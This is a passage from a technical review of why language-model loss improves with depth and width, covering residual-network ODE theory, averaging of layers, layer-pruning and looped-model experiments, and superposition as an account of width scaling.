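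The researchers also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 48 layers and between 1 million and 600 million parameters. When they compared networks of equal size, the deeper one had no advantage at small sizes and overtook the shallower one at larger sizes. The width at which this happened rose exponentially with depth, as the theory predicts:

ln m = 5.04 + 0.0555 ℓ.

The line fits the six measured crossing points very well, but it is much less steep than the theory predicts. If the threshold were log₃ m, ln m would rise by 1.10 per layer, about 20 times as fast as in the fit. At GPT-3's width, the fit gives about 79 useful layers, while the theorem gives fewer than 9. The experiments therefore support a logarithmic relation between useful depth and width, but not the theorem's numbers. They also showed that small networks can be too deep and do worse than shallower ones of the same size,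 which the theory does not predict. Based on the fit, Levine and colleagues judged GPT-3's 96 layers too many for its 175 billion parameters and suggested 80. For a trillion parameters, they recommended 95 layers and a width of about 30,000.

The logarithm in this theory relates the best depth to the width, not the loss to the depth. Composition alone doesn't determine a loss curve. If each level of abstraction removed a fixed fraction of the remaining loss, the loss would fall exponentially with depth. If a task had only ten levels, further layers would not reduce the loss. A logarithmic curve would require the gain from the kth layer to shrink as 1/k, and nothing in the account implies this.

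### Refinement of a smooth path

Suppose instead that the ideal computation changes the vector gradually. Let s run from 0 at the input to 1 at the output, and let the vector follow the differential equation

dh/ds = f(h, s).

Euler's method solves such an equation approximately. It finds the direction of the path at the current point, moves a distance 1/ℓ in a straight line, and repeats:

h(s + 1/ℓ) = h(s) + f(h(s), s)/ℓ.

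This is a residual network whose updates shrink as 1/ℓ. Adding layers makes the steps shorter.

Each straight step misses the curvature of the path, which by Taylor's theorem causes an error of about half the second derivative of h times 1/ℓ². If the errors from all ℓ steps point the same way, they add up to a total of order ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of the number of steps, giving a total of order √ℓ × 1/ℓ² = ℓ^(−3/2).

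The loss is at its minimum at the best possible output, so its slope there is zero and a small error in the vector raises it in proportion to the square of that error. The excess loss therefore falls as 1/ℓ³ if the errors are independent and as 1/ℓ² in the worst case.

The derivation of 1/ℓ³ makes a substantial assumption that the errors in different layers are independent. Take the equation dh/ds = s, starting from h = 0. The exact path ends at 1/2. Euler's method falls short by 1/(2ℓ²) at every step, so the errors add up and it ends 1/(2ℓ) too low. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) uses an equation of this form to show that its general error bound cannot be improved. A trained network may do better, because it can make its updates slightly larger to offset a systematic shortfall, but the derivation doesn't prove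 that it will.

Refinement also requires smoothness: neighbouring layers must do nearly the same thing. Sander and colleagues give a counterexample in which the weights alternate between 1 and −1 and each update is the square of the weight divided by the number of layers. The network moves its vector by 1 in total, but a continuous path that interpolates between the weights moves it by only 1/3, however many layers there are. They also proved that, in networks with linear layers, training preserves smoothness if neighbouring layers start close together and the initial loss is small.

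Standard training starts from independent random weights, so neighbouring layers don't start with similar weights. *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* finds that independent weights, with updates scaled by 1/√ℓ, lead to an equation with a random term, whose path is jagged at every scale. An ordinary differential equation requires weights that vary smoothly from layer to layer, and updates scaled by 1/ℓ.

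Training doesn't reliably smooth the weights either. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) found that trained networks could approach a different ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither, depending on details such as the smoothness of the activation function. *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022) reports that with tanh, which is smooth, the rescaled weights approached a continuous function of depth. With ReLU, which has a kink at zero, only their running sum converged, and its limit was an irregular curve.

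Even so, random initial weights can lead to a smooth limit if there are enough of them to average over. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, considered networks with u units in each layer, where a unit is a neuron or an attention head, and with updates scaled by 1/(ℓu). After a fixed number of training steps, the distance between such a network and its infinitely deep limit is at most of order

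1/ℓ + 1/√(ℓu).

The first term is Euler's step error. The second is a sampling error, because the network has only ℓu random units while the limit averages over infinitely many. Experiments on small networks matched both rates. When Chizat also tracked the width m for feed-forward layers, the sampling term became √(m/(ℓu)). Since u is usually comparable to m, this term falls as 1/√ℓ, more slowly than the step error, and its square falls as 1/ℓ. So a network can approximate a smooth path and still improve at the slower rate that averaging predicts. The theorem concerns the distance to an infinitely deep network trained for equally long, and that infinitely deep network may not have reached its lowest loss.

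### Averaging similar layers

In the averaging account, every layer estimates the whole transformation and contributes 1/ℓ of the result. If the estimate of layer l is wrong by e_l, the final error is

(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_ℓ)/ℓ.

Each layer contributes an error of order 1/ℓ. If the errors are independent and average to zero, their sum is of order √ℓ × 1/ℓ = 1/√ℓ. The loss is again quadratic in the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ. This derivation doesn't require smoothness, but it depends heavily on independence. If each layer's error has variance σ² and any two have correlation r, the mean squared error is

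σ² × (r + (1 − r)/ℓ).

Even if the layers' errors have a correlation of only 0.1, a tenth of the single-layer error remains no matter how many layers the network has. For a simplified transformer, Peng and colleagues derived an exact formula that splits the error into a term for what all layers share and a term, divided by the number of layers ℓ, for the differences between them. Averaging therefore makes the error fall as a power law toward a floor set by the shared error. A different architecture might lower that floor, but it could not lower the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of text.

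The averaging law is easiest to check with separate models, because one model's errors can't affect another's. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained 300-million-parameter language models on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data, and then averaged the outputs of K models. As K grew, the loss approached an estimated floor of 3.34, and the excess above that floor shrank roughly as 1/K. Training each model for longer and with weaker regularization made it worse on its own but lowered the estimated floor to 3.27. That fits the formula if the new settings made the models' individual errors larger and their shared error smaller.

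Layers within one network are less independent than separate models because they train together and each takes as input a vector that earlier layers have changed. If later layers learned to correct specific mistakes of earlier ones, the loss could fall faster than 1/ℓ.

### What doubling the depth would gain

The table applies these rates to networks with 12, 24 and 48 layers. It covers only the part of the loss that more layers can remove, scaled to equal 1 at 12 layers. The last column is a logarithmic curve chosen to match averaging at 12 and 24 layers.

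| Layers | Averaging (1/ℓ) | Refinement, worst case (1/ℓ²) | Refinement, independent errors (1/ℓ³) | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 48 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0 |

Under averaging, the first 12 added layers remove half of this loss and the next 24 remove another quarter, so the gain per layer drops from about 4 percent of the original loss to 1 percent. Under refinement with independent errors, the first 12 added layers remove seven eighths of the loss, so the gain per layer drops even more steeply.

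None of the derivations yields a logarithm in depth, and the exponents are too large for a logarithm to work even as an approximation. For an exponent of 1, the formula 1 − ln(ℓ/12) already gives 0.31 at 24 layers, where the true value is 0.50.

### Experiments with artificial teachers

To test the derivations, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on tasks whose internal structure they had chosen. A fixed "teacher" network with 128 layers turned random input vectors into probabilities for 128 possible outputs, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce those probabilities. All the networks had width 32 and consisted of feed-forward layers with residual connections, without attention. Because the students were as wide as the teacher, they had room for everything it represented, so any remaining error had to come from the transformation.

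Some teachers had "tied" layers, which all shared the same weights, so the vector followed a smooth path. In others, each layer had its own random weights, and the path resembled a random walk. The teachers also varied in temperature, a number that divides their outputs before softmax. A low temperature gives sharp targets, with nearly all the probability on one output, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly.

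After 40,000 training steps, students trained on teachers with independent layers had a depth exponent close to 1 at every temperature. When the teacher's layers were tied, the exponent rose from about 1 with the sharpest targets to about 3 with the softest.

An exponent of 1 alone therefore doesn't distinguish averaging from refinement. Liu and colleagues explain the low values for tied layers by incomplete training. The prediction of 1/ℓ³ assumes that each student layer has learned the correct local direction, so the only error left comes from taking a straight step. Until a layer has learned that direction, it also makes an error of order 1/ℓ, which is the error in its direction multiplied by the step length. If these errors are independent, they add up to order 1/√ℓ across the ℓ layers, and the loss, which scales as the square of the total error, falls as 1/ℓ.

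Longer runs support the explanation. With soft targets, the exponent started near 1 and approached 3 late in training, with no clean power law in between. With sharp targets, the exponent was rising much more slowly, and the loss was still falling when training ended after 80,000 steps.

A further experiment separated the two cases more clearly. The researchers gave each student block two feed-forward networks in succession, so that the first could estimate the vector halfway through the step. Numerical analysts use this method to follow smooth paths more accurately, and here it should raise the exponent to between 4 and 5. For tied teachers the exponent rose to about 4, and it might have risen further if the deepest students had converged. For independent teachers it stayed near 1. Since the method helps only if there is a smooth path to follow, this is good evidence against refinement in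 the independent case.

The evidence that those students were averaging is less direct. It consists of the exponent and the pattern of updates, which were similar in size across layers, shrank in inverse proportion to depth, and were almost at right angles to those in neighbouring layers. The angles alone can't establish averaging, since students of tied teachers also had fairly large angles between updates, perhaps because of limited training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same exponent and pattern.

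### Exponents that depend on the data

Layers can also carry out successive steps of an algorithm, in which case the exponent may depend on the data. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses transformers with linear attention, which omits softmax. The transformers must infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt and apply it to a new input. In the paper's model, each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the examples.

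Some directions in the data vary more than others, and the network learns those first. In a direction with variance λ, each layer multiplies the remaining error by about 1 − λ/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest variance. The loss from that direction is then proportional to

(1 − λ/λ₁)^(2ℓ).

A direction whose variance is a hundredth of the largest keeps 79 percent of its loss after 12 layers, 62 percent after 24 and 38 percent after 48. If the variances follow a power law, the losses summed over all directions follow a power law in depth, by the same argument as for a mixture of exponentials. The exponent depends on how the variances fall off and how much each direction matters to the answer, so it has no universal value such as 1 or 3.

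Added layers don't always reduce error. When every prompt drew its inputs from the same distribution and contained enough examples, the network could store in its weights a correction for the inputs' unequal variances and solve the task in a single layer. Bordelon and colleagues found that this solution failed when the distribution changed. When the important directions differed from prompt to prompt, the network couldn't store one correction for every prompt, and extra layers helped.

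Peng and colleagues kept this setting but restored softmax, and found that whether added layers helped depended on the task. When the network had to find the example that matched the new input and copy its label, one softmax layer reached zero error, so more layers could not help. When it had to average the labels of the two closest examples, networks with linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. Softmax networks kept improving as layers were added, with a fitted exponent near 1 for every distribution of variances tested.

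They attribute the difference to softmax's ability to concentrate directly on the relevant examples. As a result, the network learns strong and weak directions at similar rates, and every layer produces its own imperfect version of the same answer. The layers also shared one error that averaging couldn't remove, because softmax weights vary smoothly and so rarely place exactly half the weight on each of the two correct examples.

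However, the basic design favours this result. Its layers all read the same unchanged examples, which makes the network mathematically identical to an average of ℓ parallel predictors and rules out composition. The versions whose layers could change the examples, as they do in a standard transformer, are more informative. They showed similar signs of a 1/ℓ law, but Peng and colleagues have no clear theory of why, and they tested only artificial tasks of this kind.

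## What trained language models do with added layers

Artificial tasks can show what each account of depth predicts, but not which one fits a model trained on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked how each layer of trained language models changes the hidden vector. If layers build up levels of abstraction, an easy token should need only the first few layers, and its vector should then stop changing. A deeper model should also begin with the same steps as a shallower one and add new steps at the end. Under refinement or averaging, almost every token's vector should keep changing through all the layers, with smaller changes per layer in deeper models.

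### How far each layer turns the vector

The researchers measured the angle between the vector before and after each layer. Language models rescale the vector to a standard length before using it, so its direction matters more than its size. In their main example, the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turned the vector by close to a right angle on about 2 million tokens of web text, while a typical middle layer turned it by roughly 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees.

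An average like this could hide tokens that finish early, so Liu and colleagues treated the 24 angles for each token as one point and found that the points formed two clusters. The larger cluster held 99.6 percent of the tokens, and their vectors kept turning by similar amounts through the middle layers. For the other 0.4 percent, the vectors stopped turning early. The ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which have no earlier text to draw on. Easy words in the middle of a sentence showed no sign of finishing sooner than hard ones.

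Across Pythia models of different depths, the average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly as 1/ℓ, while the first and last layers behaved much the same at every depth. Two other families of open models, Qwen 2.5 and OPT, gave similar results, although OPT's two clusters were much closer together.

This is good evidence against a strict version of composition, in which each new layer adds a new level. It doesn't distinguish refinement from averaging, since both predict smaller steps. Liu and colleagues therefore compared the directions of neighbouring updates, which should be nearly parallel on a smooth path, and found only weak correlation. That favours averaging, but not decisively, because student networks trained on smooth teachers also had fairly large angles between neighbouring updates.

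Weak correlation between layers' updates is also hard to reconcile with averaging. If every layer contributes the same answer plus its own independent error, the shared answer should make the updates point partly the same way. If the cosine of the angle between two updates is only 0.1, each layer's squared error is nine times the answer's squared size, and an average over 24 layers still has a squared error more than a third of the answer's squared size. The layers could still be averaging, but each one would have to be very noisy.

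Liu and colleagues allow for a looser form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and averaging happens within each group. They illustrate it with Pythia-12B and the sentence "The space needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", and then restored the original vector of one token at one layer at a time. Restoring any token of the name recovered the answer in an earlier group of layers, and restoring "downtown" did so in a later group. The recovery fluctuated in size from layer to layer within each group, which the researchers interpret as redundant, noisy computation. In published traces of three other models, each group takes up a similar share of the layers whatever the total depth. The idea is plausible, but the new evidence for it comes from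 a single sentence tested on one model.

### The fitted depth exponent

The hidden vectors show how layers behave, not how much they lower the loss. To estimate that, Liu and colleagues split Chinchilla's size term into one term for width and one for depth:

L = c_m/m^(α_m) + c_ℓ/ℓ^(α_ℓ) + c_D/D^(α_D) + L₀.

They fitted the formula to the runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from the Chinchilla figure, leaving out the 40 with the highest loss. The remaining 203 runs gave a depth exponent of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3. Replacing ℓ with ℓ − 2, because the first and last layers seem to do something different from the rest, changed the estimate to 1.1 ± 0.2. The formula's predictions differed from the measured losses by 0.4 percent on average, and were equally accurate on runs held out of the fit.

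An exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 is consistent with the 1/ℓ scaling expected from averaging. It is six standard errors below 3, the value for fully trained refinement with independent errors, but less than three standard errors below 2, the worst case for refinement. If the true exponent were 1.5, doubling the depth would remove about two thirds of the depth term, compared with half for an exponent of 1.

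Part of the uncertainty comes from the Chinchilla models' depth growing roughly as the 0.67 power of their width, which makes the effects of depth and width hard to separate in a fit. The researchers also refitted 200 random resamples of the same runs and got a depth exponent of 1.01, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Two measures of the same uncertainty shouldn't differ fifteenfold. The optimizer may be stopping at nearly the same place every time in a flat region of the error surface, which would make the resampled estimates too similar, so the wider error bar is safer to use.

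The researchers also left out 40 runs, which was a defensible choice. Most of these runs came from early in training, and they did not follow the same power law as the rest. When the researchers tried different cutoffs, excluding more runs hardly changed the exponents.

The additive form is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues based it on earlier findings rather than deriving it. It assumes extra layers help equally at every width and amount of training, with any interaction too small to matter in large models. Barkeshli and colleagues criticize the simpler Chinchilla formula on the same grounds. They found it often fits much worse than curves fitted to one variable at a time, or than a small neural network trained to predict the loss. They also see little theoretical support for it.

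The assumption matters because unfinished training can also produce an exponent near 1 under refinement, as it did in the experiments with artificial teachers. Liu and colleagues set refinement aside because it predicts an exponent of 3 once training has converged, but language models usually stop training well before then. The data term D is supposed to account for the extra loss from stopping early. If that extra loss depends on depth, as it did in the teacher experiments, some of it will end up in the depth term. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms are also possible.

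### Comparing a shallow model with a deep one

If added layers only average or refine, a deep model should do what a shallow one does, but more gradually. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this on two separately trained Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 14 billion. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the large model's hidden vector from the small model's. If the large model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the maps should have predicted some of those layers badly. Instead, the best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up one model corresponded best to a layer a third of the way up the other.

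The two models also differ greatly in width, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. Averaging within functional groups would also produce a diagonal, as long as the groups grow in proportion to the whole.

Csordás and colleagues then looked for composition in multi-step problems, where it seemed most likely. They defined a depth score as the average layer position, weighted by how strongly skipping each layer changes the processing of later tokens. A model that solves subproblems in early layers and combines the results in later ones should have a higher depth score on harder problems. But the score stayed flat as competition problems from the MATH dataset got harder and as questions required chaining more facts. With only 20 examples at each level, the test could have missed a small effect, but a strong dependence on difficulty should have shown up.

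Their closer analysis of Llama 3.1 70B complicates the view that layers are similar. Around the middle of the network, the size of each layer's update dropped sharply relative to the vector it was added to. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers did. In the second half, skipping a layer affected the current prediction about as much but had little effect on the other layers and almost none on later tokens. From the midpoint on, the model's provisional prediction of the next token also moved steadily towards its final one. The second half therefore looks like a series of nearly independent adjustments to one probability distribution, which is close to averaging, while the first half looks more like layers building on one another. The conference version of the paper extends the analysis to the OLMo 2 models and suggests that these findings may help explain diminishing returns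 from scale.

### What breaks when layers are missing

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They cut out the block of layers whose input and output vectors were most alike, joined the layers on either side, and repaired the damage with a little more training. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy barely changed until they had removed 45 to 55 percent of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35 percent in Mistral 7B or about 20 percent in Qwen models. Accuracy then fell abruptly to the level of guessing.

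After repair, the test loss rose slowly and in proportion to the share of layers removed, without this flat stretch, so the layers that made no difference to MMLU still helped to predict text. A model can keep its multiple-choice score while its probabilities get worse, as long as it still gives the right option the highest probability.

Under a strict 1/ℓ law, removing a fraction f of the layers should multiply the depth term by 1/(1 − f), which is 1.25 when a fifth are gone, 2 at half and 5 at four fifths. But the measured loss of Llama 2 70B rose slowly out to about four fifths, without that steep upturn. This isn't a clean test, because Gromov and colleagues removed the least active layers first and a repaired model differs from a shallow model trained from scratch. Still, the result doesn't confirm the 1/ℓ law, although people often cite layer removal as evidence for averaging.

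Some abilities were much more fragile. As soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers, scores fell on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the common-sense continuation of a text. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and retrained it on answers that the intact model had written. The pruned model kept about 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tasks that required it to write out a solution.

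The loss persisted when they retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems:

| Model | After removal | After retraining (best) | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |

Removing a single layer could harm a model's performance. Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of each answer, so that poor fluency would not count against them. Removing certain middle layers from Llama sharply reduced accuracy. Removing layer 23 from Qwen caused a surge in unmatched brackets in computer code. The same kind of removal mostly left summaries of news articles intact.

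If all the layers were interchangeable estimates of the same thing, no single layer should matter this much for arithmetic. The result fits better with specialized circuits that rely on particular layers. Averaging across layers may still govern the test loss, because ordinary text contains little arithmetic and the loss is averaged over all tokens. Shrestha and colleagues used one graphics processor and limited data, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible. But they also tested a publicly released model that had been trained on about 94 billion more tokens after losing half its layers. After they retrained it further, it reached only about half the intact model's score on GSM8K.

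### Is wasted depth a design fault?

Weak late layers may have more to do with how engineers build transformers than with language. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) blame pre-layer normalization, which most current models use. Each layer reads a rescaled copy of the vector but adds its update to the original:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(norm(h_(l−1))).

The updates therefore stay about the same size while the vector they are added to keeps growing. If the updates are independent and have unit variance, the vector's length after l layers is about √l, and the next layer can turn it by only about 1/√l radians, which is 0.5 at layer 4 and 0.125 at layer 64.

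Sun and colleagues go further and argue that very deep layers do almost nothing. Their proof assumes that all vectors and weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, which soon stops being true during training. Even under that assumption, the proof shows only that the variance grows at a rate between linear and exponential, and their conclusion holds only if the growth is exponential. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) had derived linear growth for the same design, and linear growth weakens late layers without making them inactive.

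Dilution doesn't fully account for the angles in Pythia either. Averaged over a network of ℓ layers, the 1/√l rule gives a typical angle that shrinks as 1/√ℓ. From the shallowest Pythia model (6 layers) to the deepest (36 layers), the angle would shrink by a factor of 2.4, but the 1/ℓ trend that Liu and colleagues found gives a factor of 6. The deeper models evidently make smaller updates than dilution alone would produce.

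Sun and colleagues propose a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled copy in layer l by 1/√l. It lowered the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens from 2.69 to 2.50 nats, and the perplexity (e raised to the loss) of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71. In a smaller model, removing late layers did more damage with LayerNorm Scaling than without it, which suggests that the scaling made those layers contribute more.

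The gain of 0.19 nats at 7 billion parameters is surprisingly large. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the size term for such a model is only about 0.18 nats, so even unlimited width and depth would lower the loss by less than this change did. The comparison is rough because the text and tokens differ. A good part of the improvement probably came from faster or more stable training, since 20 billion tokens is a short run for a model this big.

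Later tests also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) applied LayerNorm Scaling to its own models and found no clear increase in depth use on three measures. If anything, the computation moved to earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase depth use. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared designs with up to 512 layers. Standard pre-normalization stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512, while LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. A design that widens the stream of information between layers had the lowest loss at every depth, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

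A network that gets worse with more layers has a training problem, since the added layers could do nothing. Neither averaging nor refinement predicts a rise in loss. The design is clearly at fault at the extreme depths where loss rises, but this doesn't show that the same fault causes diminishing returns at ordinary depths.

Another remedy, proposed by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Attention Residuals*, replaces the plain sum of updates with a weighted sum, in which each layer computes how much to take from each earlier one. Their method helped at every model size they tested. In a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for any one token, it also evened out the size of the layers' outputs and improved scores on every benchmark they ran. A more recent model with 80 billion parameters, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), also uses a version of the method.

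According to a set of notes on the *Attention Residuals* paper, the method matches a baseline trained with 1.25 times the compute. Under Chinchilla's exponents for compute, that corresponds to a 3 to 4 percent cut in the reducible loss. The gain is useful, but far too small for the plain summing of layer outputs to be the main cause of diminishing returns. Truly correcting wasted depth would make the loss fall faster as layers are added, whereas a constant saving at every size leaves the exponent unchanged.

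### Adding depth without adding parameters

A looped model passes the vector through the same block of layers several times. This adds depth without adding parameters, so looped models can be used to test whether depth helps by itself. In *Parcae*, Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) repeated the middle third of the layers in ordinary transformers about eight times and constrained the loop to keep the vector from growing without bound. The table shows their perplexities converted to test loss.

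| Parameters | Ordinary model (nats) | Looped model (nats) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.07 | 2.95 | 0.12 |
| 370 million | 2.76 | 2.67 | 0.09 |
| 770 million | 2.57 | 2.52 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.48 | 2.44 | 0.05 |

The looped model with 770 million parameters closed 87.5 percent of the gap to the ordinary model with 1.3 billion on a combined score over many benchmarks, but only about half of the gap in test loss. Repeated layers seem to help more with the benchmark tasks than with predicting average text, which matches the uneven damage from removing layers.

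The looped models saw the same data as the ordinary ones but used more computation. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) points out that running one block several times takes as much computation as running that many different blocks. Prairie and colleagues held computation fixed, so more loops meant less data. Looping still lowered the loss, and the best number of loops grew as the 0.40 power of the compute budget. On the benchmarks, though, models without loops often did better at the smallest budgets.

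Simple averaging does not easily explain why repeating a block helps. Copies of a block share the same weights, so their errors should be similar and cancel poorly. The vector changes between passes, which could make the errors differ somewhat, but refinement or composition is a more natural explanation. Running a trained model for more loops than it was trained with brought little further gain. The remaining gain shrank exponentially rather than as 1/ℓ, and one would expect exponential shrinkage if the vector were settling towards a fixed point.

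Csordás and colleagues found clearer signs of composition in models trained from scratch on maths problems. Ordinary transformers and MoEUT, a design with shared layers, both used more of their depth for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models did not have to learn to predict the question, which is largely unpredictable. Without that task, MoEUT solved 63 percent of multiplication and division problems longer than any in its training data, compared with 48 percent for the ordinary transformer. When both models had to predict the question as well, MoEUT solved 36 percent and the ordinary transformer 41 percent.

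So transformers can learn to use depth for successive steps, at least with 244 million parameters and a narrow subject. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly failed to produce this effect, which suggests that pretraining on general text is one reason large models make so little use of composition. If the 1/ℓ law holds, it may therefore reflect current training practice more than any limit of the architecture.

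### A power law with two layers

Barkeshli and colleagues got their language results, including model-size exponents close to Chinchilla's, from transformers with only two layers and a context length of 100 tokens. In nearly all their experiments, a power law in model size had 5 to 100 times less squared error than an exponential curve.

The models that produced these curves had no deep stack of layers, so neither averaging over similar layers nor gradual refinement over many steps can explain the curves. The familiar shape of the scaling curve therefore does not depend on depth.

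Depth may still affect the height of the curve. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a fixed number of layers adds a constant to the loss, and a fit with a free floor would include that constant in the floor. The 1/ℓ law would make the constant 12 times as large in a 2-layer model as in a 24-layer one. A window of 100 tokens also excludes most long-range connections in a text, where extra layers might be particularly useful. The two-layer result is therefore compatible with a separate depth term in larger models, whose depth and width grow together. But Barkeshli and colleagues added parameters only by increasing width, so the power law they measured must have a cause that works at a fixed depth.

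## Added width, and the combined effect of width and depth

The leading candidate to explain scaling at a fixed depth is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' vectors overlap. A feature is any property the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Widening the vectors reduces the overlap, so the features interfere with each other less. Combined with the 1/ℓ law for depth, this explanation also predicts how the loss falls with the total number of parameters.

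### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature had its own perpendicular direction, the network could read each one without interference, but a model of width 2,048 could store only 2,048 features, or about one for every 24 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000. Superposition fits in more features by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, the readouts of the features it overlaps pick up part of its signal.

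The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why superposition can be useful despite its drawbacks. Three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, so any two have an overlap (the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them) of −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as when no features are active. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

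### Why interference falls as 1/m

Two random directions in m dimensions can each be represented by a vector of length 1. If one vector lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first component of the other. The squares of that other vector's m components add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/m. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is therefore about √(1/1,000), or 0.03.

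Training can't improve much on random directions when there are many more vectors than dimensions. Arrange all the overlaps among n vectors in an n by n table, including each vector's overlap of 1 with itself. As a matrix, the table has eigenvalues that add up to n, and at most m of them differ from zero. The squared entries add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues, and that total is smallest, at n²/m, when the m eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting n for the diagonal and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining entries gives

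average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)),

which is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the best possible arrangement is only 8 percent better than a random one.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connect these overlaps to the test loss. Suppose the model's final vector points exactly along the vector of the correct token. Each wrong token j still gets a score s_j from its overlap with that vector. If s is the score of the correct token, the loss is

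ln(1 + Σ e^(s_j − s)), summed over the wrong tokens.

For small overlaps, e^(s_j) is about 1 + s_j + s_j²/2. Positive and negative values of s_j mostly cancel in the sum, and the remainder reflects real connections between words, which don't depend on width. The squares can't cancel, and their average is proportional to 1/m. The loss from interference therefore falls as c_m/m, where c_m is a constant. This also requires the token vectors to keep roughly the same length as the model gets wider, which measurements of open models confirmed.

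### A toy model with weak and strong superposition

To test the geometry, Liu, Liu and Gore adapted a toy model from Anthropic. Its input is a list of n numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. The network compresses the list into m numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original from them, using a ReLU and an adjustable offset for each feature. The loss is the squared error. The largest experiments used 10,240 features, with an average of one active per input, and widths (m) from 8 to 1,024.

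The researchers controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks the weights. With ordinary weight decay, the network represented roughly the m most common features and ignored the others, which is called weak superposition. Reversing the term's sign pushed every feature's vector towards length 1, so the network represented all the features with overlapping vectors, which is called strong superposition.

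Under weak superposition, the loss came almost entirely from ignored features and was proportional to their combined frequency. If the k-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to k^(−α), with α above 1, the combined frequency of the features beyond the m-th is roughly proportional to m^(−(α − 1)). A frequency exponent of 1.2 thus gives a width exponent of 0.2. When frequencies fell exponentially or linearly, the loss did not follow a power law.

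Strong superposition gave a lower loss and nearly the same width exponent however the feature frequencies were distributed: 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponential frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline. Making more features active at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

The exponent did depend on the data when frequencies fell very steeply. Liu, Liu and Gore summarize the results with the rule that the width exponent is the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so the frequencies affect it only when α exceeds 1.5. In their explanation, only about m²/2 vectors can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so the network gives the rarer features vectors with large overlaps. The total frequency of those rarer features falls as m^(−2(α − 1)).

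The explanation is incomplete. If the losses from common and rare features simply added up, the slower-falling one would dominate in wide networks, and the exponent would be the smaller of the two instead of the larger. The researchers suggest that training balances the two kinds of loss, but they present the rule as an observation and did not solve the model mathematically.

The ReLU and the offsets also matter more than the simple geometry suggests. With 1,000 equally common features in 100 dimensions, reading each feature along its own direction without the ReLU and offsets would give at least nine times the error of ignoring the features. The bound on overlaps makes a 1/m law plausible but doesn't prove that a nonlinear network must follow one.

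### Does the same law hold in language models?

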